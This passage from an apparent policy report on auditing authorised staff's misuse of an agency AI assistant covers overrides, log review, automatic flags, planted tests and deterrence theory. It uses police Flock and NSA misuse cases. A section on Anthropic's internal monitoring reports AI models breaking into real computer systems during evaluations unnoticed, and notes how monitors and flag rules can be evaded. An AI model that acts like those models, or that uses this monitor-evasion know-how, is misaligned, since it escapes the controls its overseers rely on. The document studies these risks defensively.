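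The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns for a warrant requirement, writes that the surveillance court reportedly found the FBI using a similar tool in March 2026, again without tracking or auditing the searches. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the government had still not published the ruling in late October and was reportedly appealing it.

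The agency should apply the same friction to every route in its inventory that leads to the same result. For example, an administrator who wants to profile a citizen might exempt an account from the filter, but might also be able to give the assistant a tool that reads the same records directly. If only the exemption needs approval, the number of exemptions could fall while the profiling continues.

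### Emergency overrides in hospitals

Approval takes time, which an emergency may not allow. Some requests to the FBI's deputy director waited weeks or months. An emergency override lets someone bypass the normal approval, but the system must record the use and somebody must review it afterwards. Hospitals have long used such overrides, because a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for permission to read the patient's record.

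An override meant for exceptions can become the normal way to work. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg's *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006) examined a Norwegian hospital record system in which staff could open records outside their usual permissions by giving a reason. In one month, about 43 per cent of users did so, opening the records of about 54 per cent of patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the practice was too common to count as an exception. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was so large and many of the reasons were ready-made or uninformative.

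The staff weren't necessarily doing anything wrong. If the ordinary permissions don't match how a hospital works, people need the override just to look after their patients. But a nosy employee who uses it to open a neighbour's record is very hard to spot among thousands of colleagues using the override for good reasons. Røstad and Edsberg suggested studying the informative reasons staff gave to find which ordinary permissions were missing.

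Research on drug warnings shows how quickly people get used to interruptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring one was often the right decision. Drug alerts differ from access controls, but administrators would probably also come to dismiss a confirmation box that appeared on every constraint change.

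Overrides don't have to become routine. The FBI allows staff to skip approval for a batch of searches in an emergency. From March 2022 to May 2025 it recorded 243 approved batches and three emergency ones, and ODNI reports no emergency batch searches in the year to November 2025. Staff seldom needed the exception because batches were rare by then and an FBI lawyer could normally approve one in advance, an alternative that a nurse on a night shift doesn't have.

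Emergency use can still leave the record incomplete. In three individual searches for Americans, FBI staff relied on the exception for threats to life, which let them search without prior approval but still required them to give a reason. They did not record enough facts to justify the searches.

The agency could let any administrator override the approval rule for four hours. The software would alert the internal auditor immediately, and the auditor would have two working days to confirm that there had been an emergency. If administrators used the override five times a year, the auditor could spend half an hour on each case, or two and a half hours in total. At 500 uses, the reviews would take 250 hours, and the auditor would start skimming. If the number climbs, the agency should find out which ordinary permission administrators are missing before it asks the auditor to work faster.

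### Signs that friction has become a formality

Friction can decay without anyone changing the rules. Approvers get busy, learn that requests are nearly always fine, and stop reading them. The agency could look for several signs in its own log:

- Most of the 30 exemptions a year give the same reason in the same words.
- Approvals arrive within seconds, before anybody could have opened the case file.
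- Two administrators nearly always approve each other's requests, although the software should be choosing among 11 colleagues.
- Administrators renew every exemption on the day it expires, including those for closed cases.
- People use the emergency override at ordinary times for ordinary work.

Approvers can also assume that somebody else is checking. An FBI employee once filled in a form for seven searches concerning the media and correctly marked them as needing the deputy director's approval. A lawyer approved the form without reminding the employee to get that approval. The employee then ran all seven searches without it and didn't mark them as sensitive in the system. This would not have happened if software had read the form and blocked the searches until the deputy director approved them.

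A low number of refusals is harder to interpret. An approver who passes all 50 requests in a year may not be reading them, or may have received 50 good requests. It helps to count the approver's questions and amendments too. One witness remembered Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, declining only "two or three" requests, but Abbate regularly asked for more information and sometimes sent requests back for staff to narrow.

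Nobody could check that recollection, because the FBI records only the requests that the deputy director approves. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended recording the others as well. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy further, and the inspector general's office replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

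## Reviewing the record and testing whether misuse is caught

The agency's log gains about 1,000 entries a year, and someone has to read enough of them closely to find the few that record misuse. A reviewer can pick entries at random, use software to flag unusual ones, or compare each change with the work its author was assigned. The agency needs all three methods because each misses different cases.

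### Random samples

Suppose the internal auditor reads a random 10 per cent of the year's changes. If an administrator has made one abusive change, the auditor has a 10 per cent chance of reading it. If the administrator has made five, the chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one of the five, the auditor would have to read about 45 per cent of the year's changes.

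This assumes that the auditor recognises misuse on reading it. An exemption with a plausible case number looks legitimate until someone checks the case file. If the auditor recognises only half of the abusive changes, the chance of finding at least one of five drops to 23 per cent, the same as if the auditor read 50 entries and recognised every abusive change among them.

The auditor can also concentrate on the changes that could do the most harm. Reading all 50 high-risk changes and a random 50 of the other 950 takes about as much work as reading any 100, and includes every filter exemption. The random sample is still useful because someone might have labelled a harmful edit as routine. It also gives the agency a rough idea of how much misuse its other methods miss.

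### Automatic flags

Software can check every entry. The agency might have it flag an exemption for somebody outside the fraud team, a change made at three in the morning, or an exemption that lasts only an hour. Suppose five of the 1,000 changes are abusive, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 4 per cent of the rest. It will flag four abusive changes and about 40 legitimate ones, so about nine in ten of its flags will be false.

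That is still far better than chance, since 44 entries drawn at random would contain only 0.2 abusive changes on average. The agency can easily look into 44 flags a year. But if one change in 1,000 were abusive, there would be about 50 false flags for every true one, and an organisation with 100,000 entries would have about 4,000 flags to review.

People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. This has happened at Anthropic, although with a different kind of flag. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks used to train its models), but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. The company is now tightening its rules for dismissing a flag.

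American police forces are trying out automatic flags on a much larger scale. The company Flock Safety leases them roadside cameras that record passing licence plates, and officers can look up a plate to see where the car has been. Some officers have used this to stalk people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), Flock introduced an optional tool in April that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers.

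How much a reviewer has to read depends on how strict the criteria are. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026) describes an audit of 115,578 searches that picked out about 79 for further review. The 4 per cent false-flag rate in the agency example would have produced more than 4,600. Seventy-nine is a manageable number, but it doesn't show how many improper searches the audit missed. The city also stressed that a flagged search might be proper.

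A simple monthly count of each officer's searches can pick out heavy use. In Macon County, North Carolina, one deputy made 28 per cent of all searches during the county's two-year contract with Flock, according to WFAE's *Tracking Flock use in a small county* (2026). The sheriff's office fired the deputy in October 2026 for misusing the system, and state investigators are still examining the case. A monthly count would have put the deputy at the top of the list, though some officers search a lot because of their jobs.

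Counting changes would help the agency less, because an administrator who wants to profile a former partner needs only one exemption. But 300 lookups of the same citizen by the exempt account would stand out. The flags should therefore cover what people do once a constraint is lifted, as well as the lifting itself.

### Comparing changes with people's duties

An entry can look ordinary and still have nothing to do with the person's work, so the auditor has to compare it with other records. The agency grants only 30 exemptions a year, so the auditor can check them all against the fraud team's case files. Software can do the first pass by matching the case number, the dates and the investigator's name. Starting from the staff list also helps, because an investigator who has moved to another team may still have an exempt account.

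These checks work only if the log contains a reason specific enough to check. Flock made officers type a reason before each search, and many treated it as a joke. International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found "TBD" entered as the reason for more than 6,300 searches at over 30 police agencies. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason and less than 3 per cent had a link to a criminal case.

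Flock has since replaced the free text with a menu of offences, which the foundation thinks makes improper searches easier to hide. According to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, the company will also require a case number by the end of 2026, but emergency searches will be exempt and flagged for review. A case number is easier to check than a category. One Wisconsin officer, who has pleaded not guilty to misconduct, allegedly labelled searches for a girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks.

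Comparison takes time, and a backlog can make it impractical. La Nación's *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches* quotes the acting police chief of Fall River, Massachusetts, who called it "unreasonable" to go line by line through four- or five-year-old searches. The department's supervisors look for trends and investigate further only after a "triggering event" such as a complaint. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that the chief was in effect declining to make sure each search was legitimate.

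Both have a point. Fall River's officers made more than 15,000 searches in 2025, and checking them all at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours. But the department could have checked a sample every month from the beginning. The agency's review is much easier because it covers changes to constraints, which are far rarer than uses of the system. At 20 minutes for each of the 50 high-risk changes, 15 for each of the 44 flags and 10 for each of 50 random entries, the review would take about 36 hours a year.

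### Who should do the reviewing

If a deputy to the head of digital services reviewed the agency's log, the deputy would have to question the boss's decisions and then report the answers to the boss.

In Braselton, a small town in Georgia, the police chief looked up the license plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The former girlfriend didn't feel safe reporting him to the department he led, and asked, "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" State investigators arrested him in November 2025, and he died before the case came to trial.

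Having a separate unit review the record helps, but its members can misuse the system too, so someone else has to review their use of it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, prosecutors charged a Milwaukee internal-affairs detective with misconduct after investigators found that the detective, who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, had also used Flock to follow someone.

The agency's internal auditor should report to the board, not to the head of digital services. The administrators can suggest rules for the flagging tool, since they know what normal work looks like, but they should not be able to change the rules or close flags about themselves. If an auditor is also the second approver for exemptions, another auditor should review those exemptions so that the first isn't checking their own decisions. An auditor who knows little about fraud work could borrow an investigator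 from a different office for a day each quarter.

Colleagues may see things that the auditor can't. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes an officer in Orange City, Florida, who looked up an ex-girlfriend's plate so often that a colleague noticed. The agency's administrators should be able to take such a suspicion straight to the auditor.

### What AI developers disclose about monitoring their own staff

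In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its monitoring of Claude Code, the tool its staff use most to have a model write and run programs. A supervising Claude model checks at least 10 per cent of the code edits and commands of more than 90 per cent of employees. The true coverage is higher, because the supervisor reads everything that led up to each action it checks.

The supervisor produces about 10,000 positives a week. A second model removes common false alarms and a third summarises what is left. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one transcript for every 500 original positives. Human review therefore depends heavily on the models' filtering and summaries.

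Anthropic designed this system to catch an AI that misbehaves. It might also reveal an employee using the AI improperly, but the company did not test it for that. Other software, some of it from outside vendors, monitors servers and staff computers for attackers and malicious insiders. Anthropic gave no coverage or detection figures for this software, perhaps with good reason, since they could help an insider judge the risk of being caught.

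Anthropic disclosed several gaps. A fairly small minority of employees had opted out of the AI supervisor, some because they handled user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide. This exemption is reasonable, but it means that some of the least monitored people work with some of the most sensitive material. Staff also see many commands before the AI runs them, but Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Nearly all commands are harmless, so people become less careful, and most users approve the simpler ones automatically.

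Coverage has grown since then but is not complete. In mid-August, the after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover some employees or, as rud.is reported, some activity on sensitive computer clusters. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced AI agents.

Anthropic also admitted a gap in its evaluations, the tests that it and outside firms run on its models. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In three cases, models had broken into real computer systems during these tests. The commentator thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, and doubts the company's confidence that it would notice other problems. As with the eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats, Anthropic could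 investigate because it had kept the transcripts, but nobody had reviewed the relevant ones for a long time.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress asked whether anyone had collected the network logs of the test environments "and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". Any organisation that keeps a log should be able to say who reviews it.

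#### Reviewing people the company trusts

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up anything worrying. Employees may object that a company which trusts them has no need to read their conversations with a model, but the post argues for monitoring even if every employee is trustworthy, because the AI may not be. A car maker can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering anyone outside, but an AI model may be helping to write the security software that is supposed to contain it, so the former employee compares internal use to a laboratory's work on a new pathogen. The post also advises outsiders to assume that a company can't see all its internal use unless it specifically says that it can.

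That argument concerns harm by the AI, but the actions of trusted people are also worth reviewing, partly because someone else may be using their login. In Savannah, Georgia, a police officer gave her Flock password to her husband, a federal immigration agent, who ran 983 searches in about six months without her department's knowledge. International Business Times' *ICE Agent Ran 983 Secret License Plate Searches on Mostly Hispanic Drivers* reports that an audit flagged the unusual volume on her account. The couple maintained that all the searches were for law enforcement, but her department does not share its data with his agency.

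Review can also protect honest staff. If a citizen accuses one of the agency's administrators of spying, a good record that an outsider has already checked may clear the administrator within a day.

### How misuse came to light at the NSA and in police forces

Few organisations publish how they discovered misuse by authorised people. Two of the better sources concern surveillance. Most of the people involved were users rather than administrators, but they misused access they were authorised to have, so reviewers faced much the same problem.

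In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the inspector general of the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, described 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. Most involved partners, former partners or other personal contacts. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) lists dozens of cases of police misuse and gives a clear account of how about 17 of them were first discovered.

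| How the misuse came to light | NSA | Police |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own audit or log review | 4 | 6 |
| Admission or polygraph test | 5 | 0 |
| Complaint or discovery by a victim | 1 | 6 |
| Press | 0 | 5 |
| Not clear | 2 | Most of the list |

In both sets, the organisation's own reviews uncovered a little over a third of the cases where the means of discovery is known. The real share may be lower. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing to restrict these cameras, writes that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the police cases. Neither set includes undiscovered misuse.

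#### The NSA cases

When log reviews found misuse at the NSA, they found it fairly quickly. One member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day of access, and a review of the audit records found the searches four days later. The inspector general learned of the other three cases found this way in the same year as the misuse.

Confessions could take much longer. One employee looked up a girlfriend's phone number in 2004 and reported it in 2011, shortly before a routine polygraph. Another listened to women's phone calls for about five years, until one of the women told a colleague she suspected it. No log review in the 12 cases clearly uncovered misuse that was several years old.

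All four cases found through the logs involved searches of the NSA's systems. Four of the six cases that came to light through admissions or a complaint involved an order to start collecting someone's phone calls. Reviewers may have checked searches more closely than collection orders, but there are too few cases to prove it. The agency would make a similar mistake if its auditor read what caseworkers asked the assistant but ignored what administrators did to the assistant's filters.

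#### The police cases

Logs played a larger part in the police cases than the table suggests. In at least three of the five press cases, reporters spotted odd patterns in search logs that police forces had published. In two of the victims' cases, people looked up their own plates on a website that collects such logs. Search logs therefore exposed the misuse in at least 11 of the 17 cases, but in five of those, outsiders read them.

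Some officers allegedly ran so many improper searches that it is hard to believe anyone was reviewing the logs. A Texas officer allegedly searched for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. In Indianapolis, the police chief said the department discovered the problem after one officer reported themselves (Indiana Public Media, *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras*, 2026). An audit then found thousands of searches that prosecutors allege were improper, and they charged five officers. The prosecutor also credited the press with starting much of the investigation.

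Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has cited the use of audit logs in the Braselton investigation as evidence that the safeguards work. The logs were good evidence once somebody looked at them, but the searches went on for about 13 months, and the woman first learned of them from a text message sent by the police chief. An agency also wants its logs to reveal misuse when nobody has complained, not only to prove it after a complaint.

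Automatic flags seem to have helped catch misuse. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes dozens of cases across Georgia as police forces audited their systems. Savannah's police department dismissed six employees after the tool identified possible misuse, and an audit in DeKalb County led to eight suspensions. Most of the audit cases in the institute's list also date from 2026. But only around a third of Flock's customers had switched the tool on before the company decided to make it compulsory. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports that all police customers must use the tool by 1 January, and that the tool will lock out anyone it flags until their department has reviewed the searches.

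### Planting changes to test the review

A rise in detected misuse shows that a tool catches some cases, but not how many it misses. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* objects that nobody has independently evaluated Flock's tool, and that the company's only evidence is that departments identified more misuse after the tool was introduced. A low number of detected cases is equally hard to interpret. One Florida department fired an officer over 192 improper searches. He said that nearly everybody there misused the system and that audits were too rare, but the chief said an audit had found only one offender.

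The agency can measure what its review misses by planting changes that look like misuse. The auditor's office asks a trusted administrator to exempt a test account, which can open only the records of invented citizens, and to give a false reason. Before the test, the office gives the board a sealed description of the change. This prevents anyone from leaving out an embarrassing result later, and a real offender from claiming that their exemption was a test. The people who review the log should know that tests happen, but not when.

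The test should cover what the reviewer does as well as whether the software flags the exemption, because the reviewer may close the flag without opening the case file. The agency should count a success only if somebody questions the change and reports it to the right person, and should record how long that took.

If the review catches the change in all 30 tests, the agency can be 95 per cent confident only that the review misses fewer than about 10 per cent of such changes. A review that missed 10 per cent would still have about a 4 per cent chance (0.9^30) of catching all 30.

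| Planted changes, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the review caught 27 of the 30, the miss rate could be as high as 24 per cent. The agency also can't run many tests quickly, because it makes only about one high-risk change a week. Thirty planted changes in a year would be more than a third of all the high-risk entries, and reviewers would come to expect them. At one a month, 30 tests would take two and a half years.

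Anthropic has tested its AI supervisor in a similar way, with records of AI agents doing harmful things. The supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, all 37 of a simpler set from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98 per cent of another 46. It also caught all five examples that staff had made by editing real records. These results are encouraging, but a supervisor that misses almost half of such edited records could still catch five out of five by chance. Anthropic tested only the supervisor, not the model that then filters out false alarms or the researcher who reads 20 transcripts a week, so the share of real misbehaviour that reaches a person could be much lower than these figures.

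#### Why real misuse may be harder to catch

The people who invent planted changes often have the same ideas about what misuse looks like as the people who wrote the flagging rules. If both groups think of exemptions granted at night, the test will mostly confirm that the tool catches those. A real offender may have worked at the agency for years and know which requests nobody questions. The offender also has time to learn from what reviewers let through, whereas Anthropic's staff did not rework their five edited records to get past a monitor.

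Artificial examples can also lack ordinary detail. A real exemption usually follows a phone call, an open case and a history of similar requests, so a planted one without these may stand out. The agency can reduce this problem by basing its tests on real past exemptions, changing one important fact in each, and asking someone who did not write the flag rules to design the tests.

Planted changes are harder to catch than real misuse in one respect, because they have no victims who might complain, for example, that a former partner seems to know where they have been. Victims exposed about a third of the police cases in which it is known how the misuse was discovered. A test of log review alone may therefore understate the chance that real misuse eventually comes out, though it may come out only after serious harm.

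A broader exercise can find gaps that planted log entries can't. The agency gives a trusted tester an administrator's normal access and a goal, such as obtaining the profile of an invented citizen, and lets the tester choose the method. If the tester succeeds without creating a log entry, the fault lies in the inventory or the logging, because reviewers could not have detected the tester's actions by reading the log.

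The test results can also help the agency estimate how much real misuse it has. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted changes (80 per cent) and find four real cases in the same period, the simplest estimate is that they missed one real case out of five. But if real misuse is harder to spot than the planted changes and reviewers catch only 40 per cent of it, they probably missed about six cases out of ten.

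## Working out whether the prospect of being caught deters

A review that catches most planted changes will still deter few administrators if they expect to gain more than they lose by misusing their powers. That expectation depends on what they could gain, what they could lose and how likely they think they are to lose it.

### The basic condition

Suppose an administrator gains G from misuse that goes unpunished and loses S if the agency punishes it. If the probability of punishment is p, the expected gain is (1 − p) × G and the expected loss is p × S. Misuse leaves the administrator worse off on average when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain, which happens when p is greater than G/(G + S).

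Suppose a private investigator offers an administrator €50,000 for profiles of certain citizens, and punishment would cost the administrator €450,000 in lost earnings, lost pension and legal fees. The threshold for deterrence is then a 50,000/500,000, or 10 per cent, chance of being caught.

Here p is the probability of punishment, which can be much lower than the probability of detection. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the log has at best a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of five abusive changes. If the agency punishes only one detected case in five, p is about 8 per cent, and misuse still brings an average net gain of about €9,000.

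The agency could fix this by punishing one in four detected cases, which would raise p to just over 10 per cent. If it kept punishing one in five, it would have to detect more than half of all cases or raise the loss to about €560,000. Punishing more of the detected cases is probably the cheapest option, because the agency has already paid to find them.

The formula assumes that an offender who is punished also loses the gain, as when a court confiscates a bribe. But when the gain is knowledge, such as a former partner's address, an administrator still has it after being sacked. The offender then keeps G even if caught, so misuse leaves them worse off on average only if p × S is greater than G. In the example, p has to exceed G/S, or about 11 per cent.

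The two thresholds are close only because the gain is small compared with the loss. If the gain and the loss were both €450,000, a 51 per cent chance of punishment would deter an offender who had to give up the gain, but even certain punishment would only cancel out the gain for an offender who kept it. If a foreign state offered an AI developer's employee €5 million for a model's weights, and the loss was still €450,000, p would have to exceed 92 per cent even if the employee forfeited the money. Few organisations could promise that, so deterrence is a poor substitute for preventing the misuse of such valuable powers.

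### When the auditor responds too

So far we have treated the auditor's diligence as a fixed number. In practice, auditors adjust their diligence to what they find, and administrators respond to the auditors. Game theorists call this kind of interaction an inspection game.

Suppose a check takes the agency's auditor ten minutes and costs €10, and each abusive change the auditor catches saves the agency €1,000. Suppose also that the auditor recognises every abusive change they check and the agency punishes every one. If the auditor checked everything, no administrator would misuse anything, so the checks would cost money and catch nothing. If the auditor then stopped checking, administrators would gain from misuse again, so neither checking everything nor checking nothing is stable.

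At the stable point, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. The auditor checks 10 per cent of changes, which makes administrators indifferent between honesty and misuse. Administrators misuse 1 per cent of changes, because at that rate a €10 check saves €10 on average. With 1,000 changes a year, the agency would have ten abusive ones.

If the agency doubles the punishment to €900,000, the auditor needs to check only about 5 per cent of changes, half as many as before, to leave administrators indifferent between misusing the system and not. But the rate of misuse stays at 1 per cent, because it depends only on the cost and value of a check. Halving the cost of a check, perhaps by having software match the case numbers, would halve the misuse.

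Real administrators don't adjust their dishonesty this precisely. The warning about auditors is more believable, because somebody will suggest cutting a review that has found nothing for two years.

### Committing to a rate of checking

The agency can escape this cycle by publicly committing to check 11 per cent of changes. If everyone believes it will, misuse is no longer worth the risk. This takes ten more checks a year than the stable point, or less than two hours' work, and in theory it prevents all ten abusive changes. The hard part is to keep checking when there seems to be nothing to find. The board could fix the rate, have software draw the sample, and report any missed checks to the national audit office.

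*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this kind of commitment. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patients' records. The hospital chooses the probability of auditing each possible target and the severity of punishment, and the employee, who knows both, picks the most rewarding violation. The paper argues that audits, like encryption, should work even when everybody knows the method. Random checks meet this standard better than flagging rules do. An offender who knows the rate of random checks still can't tell which changes the software will select, but one who knows that the software flags changes made at night can make them during the day.

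In the model, high fines also harm the hospital whether or not anyone offends, because they make staff fearful and less productive. So the best punishment isn't always the harshest. FBI staff's talk of "FISA jail" suggests that this harm is real, though nobody has measured it.

The mathematics is difficult because the probability of an audit and the size of the punishment multiply each other. For a fixed punishment, standard methods find the best audit plan quickly, but searching over every possible punishment could take impractically long. Blocki and colleagues found a faster method that comes as close to the best answer as the user wants. In a typical solution, the offender is equally badly off with every target, except those too unrewarding to need checks. If one target were clearly better for the offender, the auditor should move some effort there.

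The agency can apply a rough version of this by hand. The gains below are invented, and the loss is €450,000 throughout.

| Type of change | Gain from one abusive change | Changes a year | Checks needed if the agency punishes every case it finds | Checks needed if it punishes one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter exemption | €50,000 | 30 | 3 (10%) | 15 (50%) |
| Tool permission | €20,000 | 360 | 15 (4%) | 77 (21%) |
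| Standing instructions | €5,000 | 600 | 7 (1%) | 33 (5%) |

If punishment is reliable, about 25 targeted checks a year deter as well as 99 spread evenly at a rate of 10 per cent. If only one case in five is punished, the agency needs 125 targeted checks for the same deterrence. An agency that fails to act on most of what the auditor finds therefore has to make about 100 extra checks a year.

These figures are minimums, because they assume that a check always reveals misuse. The model also assumes that outsiders such as journalists discover every violation the auditor misses, which is optimistic. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a more recent paper in the field, leaves noisy or partial verification to future work. An agency whose auditor recognises only half of the abusive changes would need to double the checks in the table. If it punished one case in five, even checking every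 exemption would leave no margin.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model in *Audit Games* to cover several auditors who may each check only some targets, such as managers who audit only their direct reports. Under a rule like that, nobody at the agency could check the head of digital services.

### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have precisely defined a safeguard that leaves cheating possible but makes it visible. They needed this definition for secure computation, in which several parties calculate something together without revealing their data to each other. For example, two benefits agencies might use secure computation to find out which people claim from both, without exchanging their lists.

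Designers of cryptographic protocols traditionally planned for one of two opponents. A semi-honest opponent follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages, while a malicious one may do anything. Protection against the first takes little computation but is weak, and protection against the second was too slow for most uses. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a third, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They had in mind companies, institutions and individuals for whom the embarrassment would be too damaging.

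The definition in "Security Against Covert Adversaries" requires that the other parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor. The cheating may still succeed, and the cheater may learn everyone's secrets. An early version of the definition failed because it required a fixed chance of catching each adversary, and someone who cheats in only 1 per cent of runs can't be caught in 50 per cent of them. The final version ties the probability of detection to the probability of cheating.

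Their basic method is a spot check in which one party prepares two encrypted copies of the calculation and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. If one copy is rigged, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of opening it. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance is 90 per cent. In its simplest form, the two-copy method takes twice the work of semi-honest protection. Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, achieved a 25 per cent chance of detection for groups with an honest majority, also with about double the work.

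Even a 25 per cent chance of detection is well above the 10 per cent threshold in the €50,000 example, provided that every detected cheat is punished. If only one in five is punished, the chance of punishment falls to 5 per cent, which is below the threshold, so misuse is profitable again.

Aumann and Lindell give three versions of the definition. In the weakest, the cheater can look at the other parties' data before deciding whether cheating is worth the risk. In the middle version, the cheater must decide before seeing the data, but may still learn it if caught. In the strongest, a caught cheater learns nothing. The last two correspond to the offender who keeps the gain and the one who loses it. When detection is certain, the strongest version amounts to full prevention, while under the middle version the cheater can still learn everything but is caught each time. With a log that the auditor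 reads on Monday, the agency can achieve the middle version at best. To achieve the strongest, it would have to check each exemption before the account could open any records.

The definition also requires that the system almost never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, a cheater could blame a technical fault. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because people who may be punished anyway have less reason to stay honest. If the agency punished 2 per cent of its honest administrators by mistake, the threshold for the dishonest ones would rise from 10 to about 12 per cent.

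In the original model, a party that detects cheating can't prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) says this rules out many practical uses, and builds on a 2012 design that produces a proof any third party can check. At the agency, a tamper-evident log with outside witnesses would serve the same purpose.

The definition of the deterrence factor applies to AI administrators better than the numbers do. A factor of 50 per cent follows from a random choice between two copies, whereas the agency's 41 per cent depends on whether a tired auditor opens the case file. The agency can only estimate how often that happens by planting changes.

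### Certainty and severity in criminology

Research on crime suggests that people don't respond equally to the probability and the severity of punishment, although the two are largely interchangeable in the formula. If the offender keeps the gain, the formula gives a 10 per cent chance of losing €500,000 the same deterrent effect as a 50 per cent chance of losing €100,000. Raising the severity is cheaper than raising the probability, because an organisation can threaten dismissal without hiring another auditor.

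In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Two of the studies covered young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over and penalties increase sharply. In Florida, offending fell by a tiny and statistically insignificant amount at 18. In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points, with no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. In Richmond, Virginia, longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence than among similar people who did not, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the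 benefit.

Adding police has a clearer effect. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with similar places. Seven of nine evaluations of such patrols found significant reductions, and none found that crime had simply moved nearby.

Punishment still matters. In another randomised trial, an imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. The weak results for severity come mostly from making long sentences longer. For an agency that lets four out of five offenders off, the change would be from no punishment to some, so those results are not a reason to leave things as they are.

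Nagin also points out that being caught can itself harm offenders, who may lose their good name and the approval of their friends. In the example, with a detection rate of 41 per cent and punishment in one case out of five, misuse left the offender about €9,000 better off on average. It would stop paying if detection alone cost the offender more than about €22,000 in reputation and lost promotions. These losses depend on other people finding out, so an agency that keeps its cases secret loses this part of the deterrent.

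The police evidence applies less well to log review than to checks made before or during a change. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence discourages a crime before it happens. They also act as "apprehension agents", who catch people afterwards, but there is only limited evidence that this deters others. An auditor who reads last week's log is an apprehension agent, while a colleague who has to approve a change, or who is notified the moment it happens, is closer to a sentinel.

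Authorised misuse is also a concealed offence, and the prospect of being caught may deter concealed offences less. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. An administrator who profiles citizens for money is more like a fraudster than a robber. But administrators have careers and reputations to lose, and probably more time to think than most street offenders, so the threat of exposure may deter them more.

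Researchers disagree about how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. Tyler (2024) ranks speed second, after the likelihood of punishment and before its severity. Nagin considers the effect of speed ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with.

### Surveys of employees

Studies of workplace computer security come closer to the agency's situation, but most are weaker. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, combined 35 studies covering 10,547 observations in total. They measured the correlation between employees' beliefs about punishment and their compliance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.33 for the certainty of formal punishment, 0.29 for its severity and 0.22 for its speed. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 per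 cent of the differences in compliance between people.

Here certainty has only a small lead over severity, well within the margin of error. For malicious or partly malicious behaviour the order was reversed, with 0.40 for severity and 0.30 for certainty. This is weak evidence against the criminologists on the cases that matter most to the agency, because only one of the 35 studies concerned clearly malicious behaviour, the illegal copying of software. The rest covered things like wasting time online, failing to lock a computer or unauthorised access.

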